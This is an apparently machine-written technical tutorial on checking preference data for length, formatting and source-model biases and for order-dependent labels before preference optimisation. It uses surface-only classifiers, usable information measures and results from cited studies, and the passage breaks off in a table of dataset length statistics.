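# Checking preference data before training: labels predictable from length, formatting or source model, and labels that change when the answers swap places

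## What preference data is and how a label can mislead

Preference data is a set of comparisons called preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two responses to it, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use these pairs to train a language model that already writes fluently to give answers that people find helpful. This stage, called preference optimisation, comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. It usually also follows a round of fine-tuning on example answers.

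The label in a preference pair is meant to show which of two answers is better, but the pair doesn't record why. If the chosen answers in a dataset tend to be longer, contain more lists, or come mostly from one model, a model in training can reproduce many of the labels from those features alone. A label can also depend on the order of the answers, since some judges favour the one they read first.

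Two checks can expose these faults before preference optimisation begins. The first is to train a small classifier on surface features alone (those that can be identified without judging a response's content, such as its word count or the model that wrote it) and measure how often it predicts the label correctly. The second, an order swap, is to show each pair to the same judge again with the two responses swapped and count how often the judge picks a different response.

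### Where the labels come from

Preference labels can come from people in different ways. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three public datasets, including WebGPT and Stack. WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons between long answers to open questions, and human annotators chose the better answer in each. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on StackExchange. The chosen answer in each pair is the one with more upvotes, so the label adds up the votes of many readers, none of whom had to compare the two answers.

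The third dataset, RLCD, has no judge. Both answers were generated automatically, and the prompt was used to make one worse, for example by appending the words "generate unhelpful outputs". The label follows from how the pair was built. Another recipe takes one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model and always labels the strong model's answer as chosen. This takes little work and is probably right more often than not, but it mislabels every pair in which the weak model did better. It also means that the label can be predicted perfectly from which model wrote each answer.

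The remaining source is a language model acting as a judge, which reads the prompt and both responses and picks the better one. It is fast and inexpensive but prone to position bias, a tendency to pick the response in a given position regardless of its content.

### What a model does with a pair

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Give each response a score r. The probability that response A beats response B is then

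P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become likely, which means minimising, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the label were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The correction that training applies to the score difference is one minus the probability, so it would grow from 0.27 to 0.73. Training therefore makes larger corrections for labels that contradict the current scores, whether or not those labels are right.

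A reward model is a network that produces these scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the pairs and then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, using the same loss that is used to fit one. In DPO, the score r is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model in training gives a response to the probability that a frozen reference copy gives it. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

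This loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores and has no term for quality. Whatever the responses have in common cancels out, and any feature that regularly separates chosen from rejected responses helps lower the loss. A model trained on pairs learns these differences, and quality may be only one of them.

### Two channels into the trained model

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when a surface feature gains weight during preference optimization. They represent each response as a list of numerical features. Some are "causal" and make up the response's true quality, while others, such as length, are "spurious". They assume that the model's score is a weighted sum of these features, which reduces DPO to logistic regression on the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's.

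The analysis rests on further assumptions. Changing a spurious feature while quality stays fixed must leave human preferences unchanged. The score differences must stay small, well below 1, so that a straight line can replace the curve σ. And no feature difference may be an exact combination of the others. Under these conditions the authors solve for the weights that training reaches with unlimited data, and find that a spurious feature ends up with nonzero weight through two channels:

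- **Mean bias.** The feature differs on average between chosen and rejected responses. If chosen answers are longer on average, the very first training step already moves the model towards length.
- **Correlation leakage.** The difference in the feature goes together with the difference in quality. Part of the weight that belongs to quality then lands on the feature, even if the feature's average difference is zero.

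With one quality feature and one length feature, the solution for the weight on length comes down to

w = (2/β) · (a·L − c·Q) / (a·b − c²).

Here L and Q are the average differences in length and quality, a is the average squared quality difference, b the average squared length difference, and c the average product of the two. Take a = b = 1, c = 0.5, Q = 0.4 and β = 1, and let only the average length difference vary:

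| Average length difference L | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.07 | −0.53 |

Better answers tend to be longer in this example, so a quality gap of 0.4 alone predicts a length gap of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Training attributes to length only the part of the length gap above 0.2. If there is no average length gap, the model learns to penalise length, which is itself leakage.

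An ideal labeller falls in the middle row. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with quality as the only input, and the model observes quality, then logistic regression recovers the labeller's weights, including a zero on length, however closely length and quality correlate. The theorem of Moya and colleagues holds "generically", meaning outside a set of exceptional cases, and their proof excludes the case in which the two channels cancel exactly. A correctly specified model always produces this exact cancellation.

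So the assumption that length leaves preferences unchanged does not deliver the result by itself. Something else has to go wrong, and in the paper's experiments different things do:

- The labeller responds to the surface feature after all. In one of the linear simulations the simulated annotator weighs spurious features along with causal ones, and the model copies the annotator faithfully.
- The model sees quality only through noise. In the neural-network experiment a hidden quality variable decides the labels, and the causal inputs are noisy readings of it. The spurious inputs are readings of the same variable, one of them much cleaner, so they carry real information about the label that the causal inputs lack.
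- The size of the weights has a cap. A capped model can gain by spreading its weight over several correlated features.
- The data never separate the two. In a small reward-learning example, one causal feature and the spurious feature always change together, and no amount of fitting can tell which of them mattered.

Noisy readings are the condition most relevant to language models, because a reward model can only infer quality imperfectly from text, whereas length is available exactly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), a study of reward learning for reinforcement-learning agents, lists similar causes: distracting features that correlate with the reward, noise in the stated preferences, causal features that the model can only partly observe, and causal features that combine in complicated ways.

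A model can learn partly the wrong thing even when every label is correct. Moya and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with DPO on 5,000 synthetic choices between two hotels. Each label marked the hotel with the higher true utility, computed from price, distance, star rating and amenities. Street number, lobby size and number of employees did not affect utility but correlated with it almost perfectly in the training set. The model picked the better hotel in 92% of test pairs with the same correlation, 74% when the correlation was removed and 64% when it was reversed. The benchmark is artificial, and they leave tests on natural preference data to future work, but it shows the effect without any labelling errors.

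### Why more pairs from the same source do not help

The solution above depends on averages over the data but not on the sample size. Collecting ten times as many pairs from the same prompts, generators and judges gives more precise estimates of those averages but does not change them. Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall after deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, and a shift error, which comes from the change in conditions and does not shrink as pairs are added. In their neural-network experiment, accuracy on test pairs with the spurious correlation reversed stayed near 25%, well below guessing, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. In a follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) conclude that a remedy has to change either the training objective or the examples,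 and they choose to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses.

Relying on a surface feature such as length becomes harmful only when the feature stops tracking quality, but preference optimisation makes that likely. Training a language model to score highly will lead it to produce answers that are long without being better, which were rare among the answers the judges compared.

### Length as the whole reward

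The best-known demonstration is from 2023, when Singhal and colleagues ran RLHF on the three datasets described above, using language models of 7 billion parameters. They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula based only on length. The reward is highest at a target number of tokens (156 for WebGPT) and falls off on either side. Language models acting as simulated judges compared the results with the model before reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of comparisons that each method won, with 50% as parity. The last column shows a cruder method, which samples eight answers from the original model and keeps the longest.

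| Dataset | Learned reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The simulated judges may simply have liked long answers, and the authors concede that their measure may have such a bias. The last column is evidence that this bias is not the full explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest-of-eight answers were longer than those from the length-only reward, yet they won far less often. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also seems to have contributed to the length-only reward's wins, because without it that reward won just 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The experiment therefore shows that, on this measure, three learned reward models gave almost no improvement over the length-only reward, but it does not show that long answers are good answers.

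Length also accounted for much of the reward that learned reward models gave. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT remained, against 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. A slight imbalance in the labels can lead to a reward that depends heavily on length. The longer answer was chosen in only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, but the scores from the reward model trained on them had an average correlation of 0.72 with length across eight answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models scored the two answers almost equally on most pairs, and where the models became confident, rightly or wrongly, their scores mostly followed length.

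### Shortcuts, correlates and unstable labels

A surface feature can predict the label without the data being faulty. A longer answer may be longer because it includes a step that the other left out, and Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate thing to optimise where it reflects more information. Length is then a correlate of quality. It becomes an invalid shortcut when a model rewards length itself and so scores a padded version of an answer above the plain one. One way to tell the two cases apart is to imagine changing only the feature, with the content equally good, and ask whether the preference should change. If the prompt asks for a fifty-word summary, the preference should change with length, because length is then part of quality.

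The same feature can be both real evidence of quality and a misleading shortcut within one dataset, and a classifier given only surface features cannot distinguish the two. A high score from it means that the label is predictable without reading the answers. Whether that matters depends on what the trained model will have to do. For example, a stronger model writes better answers on average, so its name is real evidence of quality in a mixed dataset. During reinforcement learning, however, every candidate answer comes from the model being trained. A reward model that had learned to recognise authorship would have little basis for ranking those answers beyond how closely each resembles the stronger model's style.

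A label is unstable if the judge picks the other response when the order is swapped, and wrong if it marks the worse response as better. A label can have either problem without the other. If a judge always picks the first response in 1,000 pairs, with the responses in each pair randomly ordered, swapping them changes all 1,000 choices, but about 500 of the original labels are still correct by chance. A judge that always picks the longer response never changes its choice after a swap, but it is wrong whenever the shorter response is better. The order swap therefore reveals the first judge's bias but not the second's. A classifier given only response length predicts the second judge's choices perfectly, but does no better than chance on the first judge's.

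Both checks belong before preference optimisation because the pairs already contain the quantities that determine what the model will learn, and developers can measure them without training a large model. After training, the evidence is harder to interpret, partly because the judges that score the finished model may share the biases of those that labelled the data. The order swap requires a judge who can label the pair again, so only the check on surface features applies to pairs labelled by upvotes or by construction.

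## Building a predictor that sees only surface features

A surface-only predictor is a small classifier that uses a few measurements of the two responses in a pair, such as their lengths, but not their text, to guess which one the judge chose. If its accuracy is above 50% on pairs it did not train on, the labels are at least that predictable from those measurements. It trains in seconds, so developers can repeat the check on every new batch of preference data.

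Simple counts are a good start. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models come to prefer harmful answers, reports the average number of tokens and hedging words in the chosen and rejected responses of its datasets. It also gives the share of pairs in which the chosen response has more of each, where a share near one half means balance. The two harmful training sets were balanced on both measures. In the control set, where the more polite answer is chosen, the chosen responses were 29% longer and had 37% more hedging words. They also contained an exclamation mark in 41% of pairs, while the rejected responses never did.

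The imbalance in hedges seems to have carried over into the trained model. On the evaluation pairs, the rank correlation between the difference in hedges and the difference in reward scores was 0.07 for the base reward model and 0.26 for the model trained on the control set.

Counts treat each feature separately, but features tend to occur together. A long answer, for example, usually has more list items and more bold text. A predictor combines the features and gives one figure for how well they predict the labels across the whole set.

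### From pairs to a table of differences

The first step is to measure each feature on both responses, A and B, and subtract B's value from A's. If A has 180 words and 2 list items, and B has 120 words and 5 list items, the pair becomes the row (60, −3). *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, computes such differences for 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset, with features that range from character count to the number of words in capitals.

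The predictor can use feature differences between the two responses as inputs because the training loss also depends only on how the responses differ. For word counts, the difference between logarithms often works better, since 50 extra words matter more in a 100-word answer than in a 1,000-word one. Each category, such as a particular source model, becomes +1 if only response A belongs to it, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise.

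The next step is to decide at random, separately for each pair, which response counts as A. The label is 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if the judge chose B. Many datasets store the chosen response first. If A is always the first response in such a dataset, every label is 1, and a classifier can score 100% without using any feature. This random assignment is separate from the order in which the judge read the responses.

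The data then need a training set and a test set, with all pairs for the same prompt in the same set. Datasets often contain several pairs per prompt, and one response can appear in more than one of them. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course text, advises splitting by prompt or conversation identifier for this reason. A model with five weights has little capacity to memorise particular responses, but a model with hundreds of features or a fine-tuned language model has much more, so near-copies of its training pairs in the test set would inflate its test score.

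### Fitting the predictor

The standard choice is a logistic regression without an intercept:

P(A chosen) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ),

where d₁ to dₖ are the feature differences, w₁ to wₖ are the weights to fit, and σ is the curve from the Bradley-Terry model. An intercept would add a fixed preference for A, and after the coin flips any such preference is noise. Without one, exchanging the two responses reverses the sign of every difference and turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.3, as it should.

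This predictor is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of surface features as the score. It is a reward model without access to the text, so its accuracy shows how accurately a reward model could predict the labels from those features alone.

The coin flips don't affect this model, because reversing the differences and the label together leaves the loss the same. They do matter for a model with an intercept, for decision trees, and for a language model that reads the two texts in order. They also guard against a scaling mistake. Many software pipelines subtract the average from every feature before fitting. If the chosen response always comes first, the average difference is part of the signal, so subtracting it removes signal that the check is meant to detect. Dividing by the standard deviation is enough to scale the features.

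### Reporting the result

The main figure is accuracy on the test pairs, counting a pair as half right when the predictor gives exactly 50%. Suppose that a dataset has 10,000 pairs and the judges chose the longer response in 6,200 of them. (All the figures for this example are arithmetic, not measurements.) The rule "pick the longer response" has an accuracy of 62%. Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000) ≈ 0.005,

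or about half a percentage point, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 63%. This rule has no weights to fit, so all 10,000 pairs can serve as the test. A fitted predictor that holds out a fifth of the data has only 2,000 test pairs and a standard error of about 1.1 points.

Repeated prompts widen the interval too. If the 10,000 pairs cover 2,000 prompts, and the longer response wins either all five pairs on a prompt or none, the data amount to 2,000 independent observations. Real data fall somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000. A bootstrap over prompts allows for this. It repeatedly draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs for each one, recomputes the accuracy, and takes the interval from the spread of the results.

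A baseline with random labels shows how accurate the predictor appears when the labels carry no signal. It replaces every label with a coin flip, refits the predictor and records its test accuracy, and repeats this a few hundred times. The results should scatter around 50%. If they centre on 53%, the procedure is inflating accuracy, most often because someone tried many features on the full dataset and kept the best before splitting it. The baseline does not reveal a leak from the order in which the answers are stored, because randomizing the labels removes that signal too. A separate test for that leak swaps A and B in every test pair, reverses the labels to match, and checks that accuracy stays the same.

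Planting a known fault in the data can also show whether the procedure is able to detect one. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a study of how well models can predict human judgements of creative work. In one case they added a footnote mark to 55% of the jokes that readers liked and to 15% of the others, and their tests detected it. If marks are added independently at those rates to chosen and rejected responses, a predictor based on them should be right on about 70% of pairs.

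### Measuring predictability in bits

Accuracy counts a correct guess the same whether it was made with 51% or 99% confidence. Usable information, also called V-information, accounts for confidence. V stands for a family of models, such as all logistic regressions on a given set of features, or all possible fine-tuned versions of a particular language model. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) builds a set of dataset tests on this measure.

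Let Y be the label and X the input. Write f[X](Y) for the probability that model f gives to the recorded label after receiving X, and f[∅](Y) for the probability that it gives with a blank input. The uncertainty about the label without and with the input is then

H(Y) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[∅](Y),

H(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y),

and the usable information is the difference between them:

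I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The coin flips make both labels equally common, so H(Y) is 1 bit and the information lies between 0 and 1 bit. In practice, nobody can find the best model in a large family, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a language model with the input and another without it, then compare the two on held-out pairs.

If V contained every possible function, the result would be Shannon's mutual information, which no processing of the input can increase. When V is a limited family of functions, processing can increase the result. For example, a language model may be poor at counting words, so it may predict the label more easily from word counts than from the full text.

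A conditional version measures what the text adds once the model already has a feature Φ(X), such as the length difference:

I(X → Y | Φ(X)) = H(Y | Φ(X)) − H(Y | Φ(X) and X).

A version for single pairs compares the model g, trained without input, with the model g′, trained with it:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y).

If g gives each label a probability of 0.5 and g′ gives the recorded label 0.8, this pointwise value is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits. If g′ gives it only 0.1, the value is −2.32 bits, which means the input lowered the probability of the recorded label. Pairs with negative values are a good place to look for labelling errors. Zhang and colleagues read the eight pairs with the lowest values in HH-harmless, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the less harmful of two replies, and judged three mislabelled and three ambiguous. Eight pairs are too few to estimate an error rate.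 They later used the same values to filter data before DPO.

In the example of 10,000 pairs, the best constant prediction gives the longer response a 0.62 probability of being preferred. The remaining uncertainty is −0.62 log₂ 0.62 − 0.38 log₂ 0.38 = 0.958 bits, so length supplies about 0.042 bits. The table applies the same calculation to other accuracies, assuming the predictor is equally confident about every pair.

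| Accuracy | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 52% | 0.001 |
| 56% | 0.010 |
| 62% | 0.042 |
| 65% | 0.066 |
| 70% | 0.119 |
| 80% | 0.278 |

Accuracy and bits can differ widely when the predictor's confidence varies between pairs. In the politeness data above, a predictor that uses only exclamation marks can predict the label with certainty for 41% of pairs and is at chance on the rest. Its accuracy is about 70%, but it extracts 0.41 bits, more than three times the figure in the table. Reporting both numbers shows whether a feature makes all the labels slightly more predictable or completely determines some of them.

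### The Data Checklist tests

Zhang and colleagues define ten tests, each of which compares an amount of usable information with a small tolerance, 0.01 bits in their experiments. They need a tolerance because an estimate from finite data can land slightly above or below zero even when the true value is zero. Four of the tests describe the role of a feature Φ such as length:

- Applicability: the feature alone gives more than 0.01 bits about the label.
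- Sufficiency: once the model has the feature, the full text adds less than 0.01 bits.
- Exclusivity: everything in the text except the feature, written Φ′, gives less than 0.01 bits.
- Necessity: once the model has Φ′, the full text still adds more than 0.01 bits.

Passing a test is not always desirable. On HH-harmless, swear words passed applicability and failed sufficiency, and Zhang and colleagues consider both results desirable. The dataset would be missing an important kind of harm if swear words didn't help predict its labels, and would represent harm too simplistically if they were enough to predict every label.

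The paper examines length in two datasets, using T5-base, a small language model. SHP contains 385,000 preferences between Reddit responses, with labels based on upvotes. HH-helpful contains 44,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two model replies. On SHP, the full text gave 0.117 bits.

| Test for length | SHP (bits) | Result | HH-helpful (bits) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
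| Applicability | 0.066 | pass | 0.037 | pass |
| Sufficiency | 0.069 | fail | 0.079 | fail |
| Exclusivity | 0.031 | fail | – | – |
| Necessity | 0.073 | pass | – | – |

Length therefore helps to predict the label in both datasets, but the text contains additional predictive information. The applicability and sufficiency figures add up to the information T5-base extracts from length and text together, which is 0.135 bits on SHP and 0.116 on HH-helpful. Length alone accounts for about half of that total on SHP and about a third on HH-helpful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that length is a more common artefact in web data than in crowdsourced data, but one dataset of each kind is weak evidence for a general rule.

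The exclusivity result is harder to interpret. To remove length, Zhang and colleagues repeated the shorter response until it was as long as the other. A model can detect repeated text, so it may still identify which response was shorter, and some of the 0.031 bits may come from length.

The estimates are also less precise than the tolerance suggests. The exclusivity and necessity figures add up to 0.104 bits, the estimated information in the length-matched text and the original text together. In theory, this total should be at least the 0.117 bits from the original text alone, but it is 0.013 lower, a gap larger than the tolerance. Estimates from smaller samples are worse. When Zhang and colleagues tested word rarity separately on parts of SHP, one part gave −0.086 bits, although the true quantity can't be negative. Word rarity passed in the same breakdown with scores of 0.017 and 0.029,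 which could easily be errors of the same kind. A result near 0.01 can't be interpreted without several training runs using different random seeds.

A limit of 0.01 bits, or 56% accuracy, is not safe either. In WebGPT, the longer answer is preferred in 55.7% of pairs, which works out to about 0.009 bits. This slight tilt fails the applicability test, yet the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on those pairs followed length closely.

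### Choosing features by hand or by discovery

Length, list items, headings, bold text, exclamation marks and refusal phrases make a reasonable starting list of features. Each takes a line or two of code to measure, and a large weight on any of them is easy to interpret. But the predictor can only find patterns in features that someone thought to measure.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose the features. The model receives sample texts without their labels and writes each feature as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program runs every feature on the data, merges near-duplicates and splits the data into two parts. It keeps a feature only if the feature's link to the label is statistically significant in the first part, after correcting for the number of features tried, and again in the second. Because the features are code,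 anyone can run them on another dataset and get the same result each time.

Most of the method's tests concern text classifiers, but Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery stage on RewardBench 2, a six-part benchmark for reward models. In the Focus part, nine of the ten strongest features concerned length or formatting rather than particular words, and they marked the rejected responses. In Factuality, markdown headings predicted the label. In Safety, the odds of the associated label were 161 times as high with an apologetic refusal as without one (an odds ratio of 161). A refusal is often the right answer to a harmful request, so this feature may well correlate with quality. In the part on precise instruction following, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this could mean either that the labels have no surface signal or that simple true-or-false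 patterns cannot express the signal.

Discovery can also start from the numbers inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a text) as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, many of which correspond to something people can name. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply this to preference data in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. A dataset can reveal a preference for headings, for example, only if some of its pairs differ in headings. Across seven datasets, they find that a few interpretable features explain most of the preference signal that a predictor can recover. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports a similar result for six datasets, in which five to ten concepts account for much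 of the signal. One of its examples is "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers".

Features found in this way need sorting, because an autoencoder will pick up "explains each step" as readily as "uses headers", and only the second is a surface feature. Spangher and colleagues pool the output of four discovery methods, one of them based on sparse autoencoders, and test each feature for signs that it is spurious. They check whether it reflects something outside the text, such as the time of posting, and whether it predicts the label only because it accompanies another feature. A language model then gives a final opinion. On upvotes for short stories on Reddit, controlling for up to 70 spurious features lowered the full model's AUC by about 0.05, from 0.79. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random successful text above a random unsuccessful one.)

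They also estimate how much the search has missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If most of the features proposed in the last round had already turned up in earlier rounds, few are probably left. Let G be the accuracy gained in the last round and μ the share of its proposals that were new. The accuracy still to be gained is at most about G · μ / (1 − μ), plus an allowance for a rare but valuable feature. If the last round added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, the first term is 0.001. The estimate assumes that more valuable features tend to turn up first. In a check that cut seven searches short at 30 points, the later gain never exceeded the first term.

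A feature can predict the label in the data without influencing the trained model. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this by editing features out of texts while keeping the meaning, then measuring how a classifier's prediction changed. Of ten features that passed the statistical tests on a language-inference dataset, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on a feature with an odds ratio of 10. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) similarly concludes that a high score from a predictor given only part of the input is a reason to suspect that a full model ignores the rest, but not proof. A high score on preference data is still worth acting on, because the check happens before there is a trained model to test.

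### A style audit of a recent benchmark

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used surface-only predictors to check 2,830 pairs they had constructed. Each pair contains two responses to a particular user's question. The language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote the chosen response to meet that user's stated needs and the rejected one to avoid meeting them. Human raters scored both kinds highly for accuracy and relevance, though they scored the rejected ones somewhat lower. The different instructions could also have led the model to write the chosen and rejected responses in different styles.

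The audit trained two logistic regressions. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", which reveal little about content. The other used five measurements of style: token count, sentence count, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation. The audit trained on data from four fifths of the users and tested on the rest, separately for each of three subject areas.

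| Features | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Five style measurements | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

Since neither predictor exceeded 65%, Ma and colleagues conclude that style does not reliably reveal the label and that the construction leaves no exploitable stylistic shortcut. A fifth of each subject area is roughly 150 to 215 pairs, which gives standard errors of three to four points. All six accuracies are at least three standard errors above 50%, so the figures support only a weaker claim. If a predictor is equally confident on every pair, 65% accuracy corresponds to 0.066 bits, the same amount that length alone supplied on SHP, where Zhang and colleagues called it an artefact. On the arts questions, the best reward model in the paper reached 72.4%. The predictor using function-word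 frequencies gained about two thirds as much over chance, though it had the advantage of training on pairs from the benchmark.

Ma and colleagues also tested paraphrases. They instructed another language model to rewrite every response, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and sentence structure. Across six reward models, average accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. This is good evidence that those six models were not relying on particular wordings, but weaker evidence about features that a paraphrase tends to preserve, such as length.

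The six reward models had also not been trained on these pairs. That is fine for a benchmark, which ranks existing models, but with training data we need to know whether a new model would learn the style. An accuracy of 65% from style alone suggests that it could. A more direct test would be to train a reward model on the original pairs and measure its accuracy on paraphrased ones.

### Why a score near 50% does not clear the data

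If a predictor predicts the labels poorly, that shows only that one kind of model found no pattern in one list of features. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this problem with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers often test such data with a model that receives only the hypothesis, much as a surface-only predictor receives only surface features.

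Feng and colleagues added a code word to each sentence in a pair. The words A and B together meant "implies", A and F meant "contradicts", and A and D meant "neither". Other combinations followed the same scheme, so no single word indicated the label. The code words therefore didn't help a model that saw only one sentence of each pair do better than guessing, but a model that saw both could use them to get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

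A predictor that sees only response length can miss a length preference that depends on the prompt. Suppose that half the prompts ask for explanations, where judges choose the longer response 80% of the time, and half ask for quick facts, where they choose the shorter one 80% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the longer response is chosen in half the pairs, so the predictor scores 50%. A reward model that also receives the prompt can learn both rules and reach 80% using no feature of the responses except length. To detect this, the predictor needs the length difference multiplied by the prompt type, or a separate fit for each type. Adding prompt type as an ordinary feature would not help, because both responses share a prompt and the difference between them is always zero.

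A preference for a middle value is just as easy to miss. If judges like answers of about 200 words, the longer response wins when both are short and loses when both are long. These effects can cancel, so that distance from 200 words predicts the label but length itself does not. Decision trees that receive both lengths can find such patterns without anyone specifying them, provided that the coin flips are in place.

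Real datasets contain patterns of this kind too. On SNLI itself, the hypothesis-only model of Feng and colleagues scored 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of them, adding "camera" changed the answer for "The young boy is crying" from "implies" to "contradicts", apparently because people near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

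Adding features makes a low score more informative, but no list can cover every shortcut, since writing them all down would amount to solving the task by hand. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, went further by using wrong answers that had fooled a group of partial-input and rule-based classifiers. BERT, a stronger model that received the full input, still solved the dataset easily.

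## Testing for length and formatting

Length and formatting are easy to count. Most mistakes come from measuring the wrong text or from reducing thousands of pairs to a single average.

### What to count

Length can mean characters, words or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). The three usually rise together, but table borders and bold markers add characters without adding words, and counting words by spaces fails for Chinese and Japanese. Token counts also depend on which model's tokenizer splits the text. Recording both character and word counts shows whether a result depends on the unit.

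Most formatting in chat data is Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark bold text, headings and lists. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, count paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and double asterisks, which mark bold text in Markdown. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, track seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. The table gives workable definitions for the most common features.

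| Feature | What to count | Common false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph breaks | Two or more line breaks in a row | Blank lines inside code |
| Bold text | Double asterisks, divided by two | Powers in Python code |
| List items | Lines that start with a hyphen, an asterisk or a number and full stop | Dialogue that opens with a dash |
| Headings | Lines that start with one to six hash signs and a space | Comments in code |
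| Exclamation marks | Every "!" | Factorials, "not equal" signs in code |
| Emojis | Characters in the Unicode emoji ranges | One visible emoji built from several characters |

Code causes most of the false matches, so it helps to remove code blocks before counting formatting but keep them when measuring length. Both a count and a yes-or-no flag are useful for each formatting feature, since a judge may react to the presence of a list but not to additional items in it.

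The script must also measure the right text. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a study of methods for selecting training examples, measures responses before any truncation, which would shrink the largest gaps in length. It locates responses by their position in the conversation because some answers in its data are tagged as the user's.

### Differences, ratios and win rates

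Suppose a dataset has only two pairs. In one, the chosen answer has 40 words and the rejected answer 20. In the other, the chosen answer has 900 words and the rejected answer 1,000. The chosen answers average 470 words and the rejected ones 510, so the judge seems to prefer shorter answers. But the length ratios within the pairs are 2 and 0.9, with a geometric mean of 1.34, so by this measure the chosen answer is typically a third longer. The longer answer wins half the time, which suggests no preference at all. All three summaries are correct, but they differ because long pairs dominate the average difference, ratios measure the gap relative to the length of the answers, and the win rate counts only which answer is longer.

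A percentage difference in length can be misleadingly small when the measured text includes earlier turns shared by both responses. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which has 160,800 training pairs. The chosen responses average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. The sample rows in the paper contain whole conversations, so both averages seem to include earlier turns that are identical within a pair. This shared text doesn't change the 16-character difference, but it lowers the percentage. If the final replies averaged 200 characters, the same 16 characters would be a difference of about 8%.

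A length test should also state how it counts pairs of equal length. *High-Value Training Data* keeps them in the denominator and reports that the shorter response was chosen in 40.3% of its human preference pairs. The longer response was therefore chosen in at most 59.7%, and less if any pairs were equal in length. Dropping the equal-length pairs, or counting each as half a win, would change the figure.

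### How large the skews are

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared average word counts in four datasets. LMSYS-Arena records votes by users of a public chatbot site, and RLHFlow-Preference merges many open datasets. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback after scoring each answer on four qualities, including truthfulness. AlpacaEval is an evaluation set in which GPT-4 compares other models' answers with its own.

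| Dataset | Labels from | Chosen (words) | Rejected (words) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 86 | 1.36 |
| LMSYS-Arena | Users | 192 | 160 | 32 | 1.20 |
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed | 167 | 140 | 27 | 1.19 |
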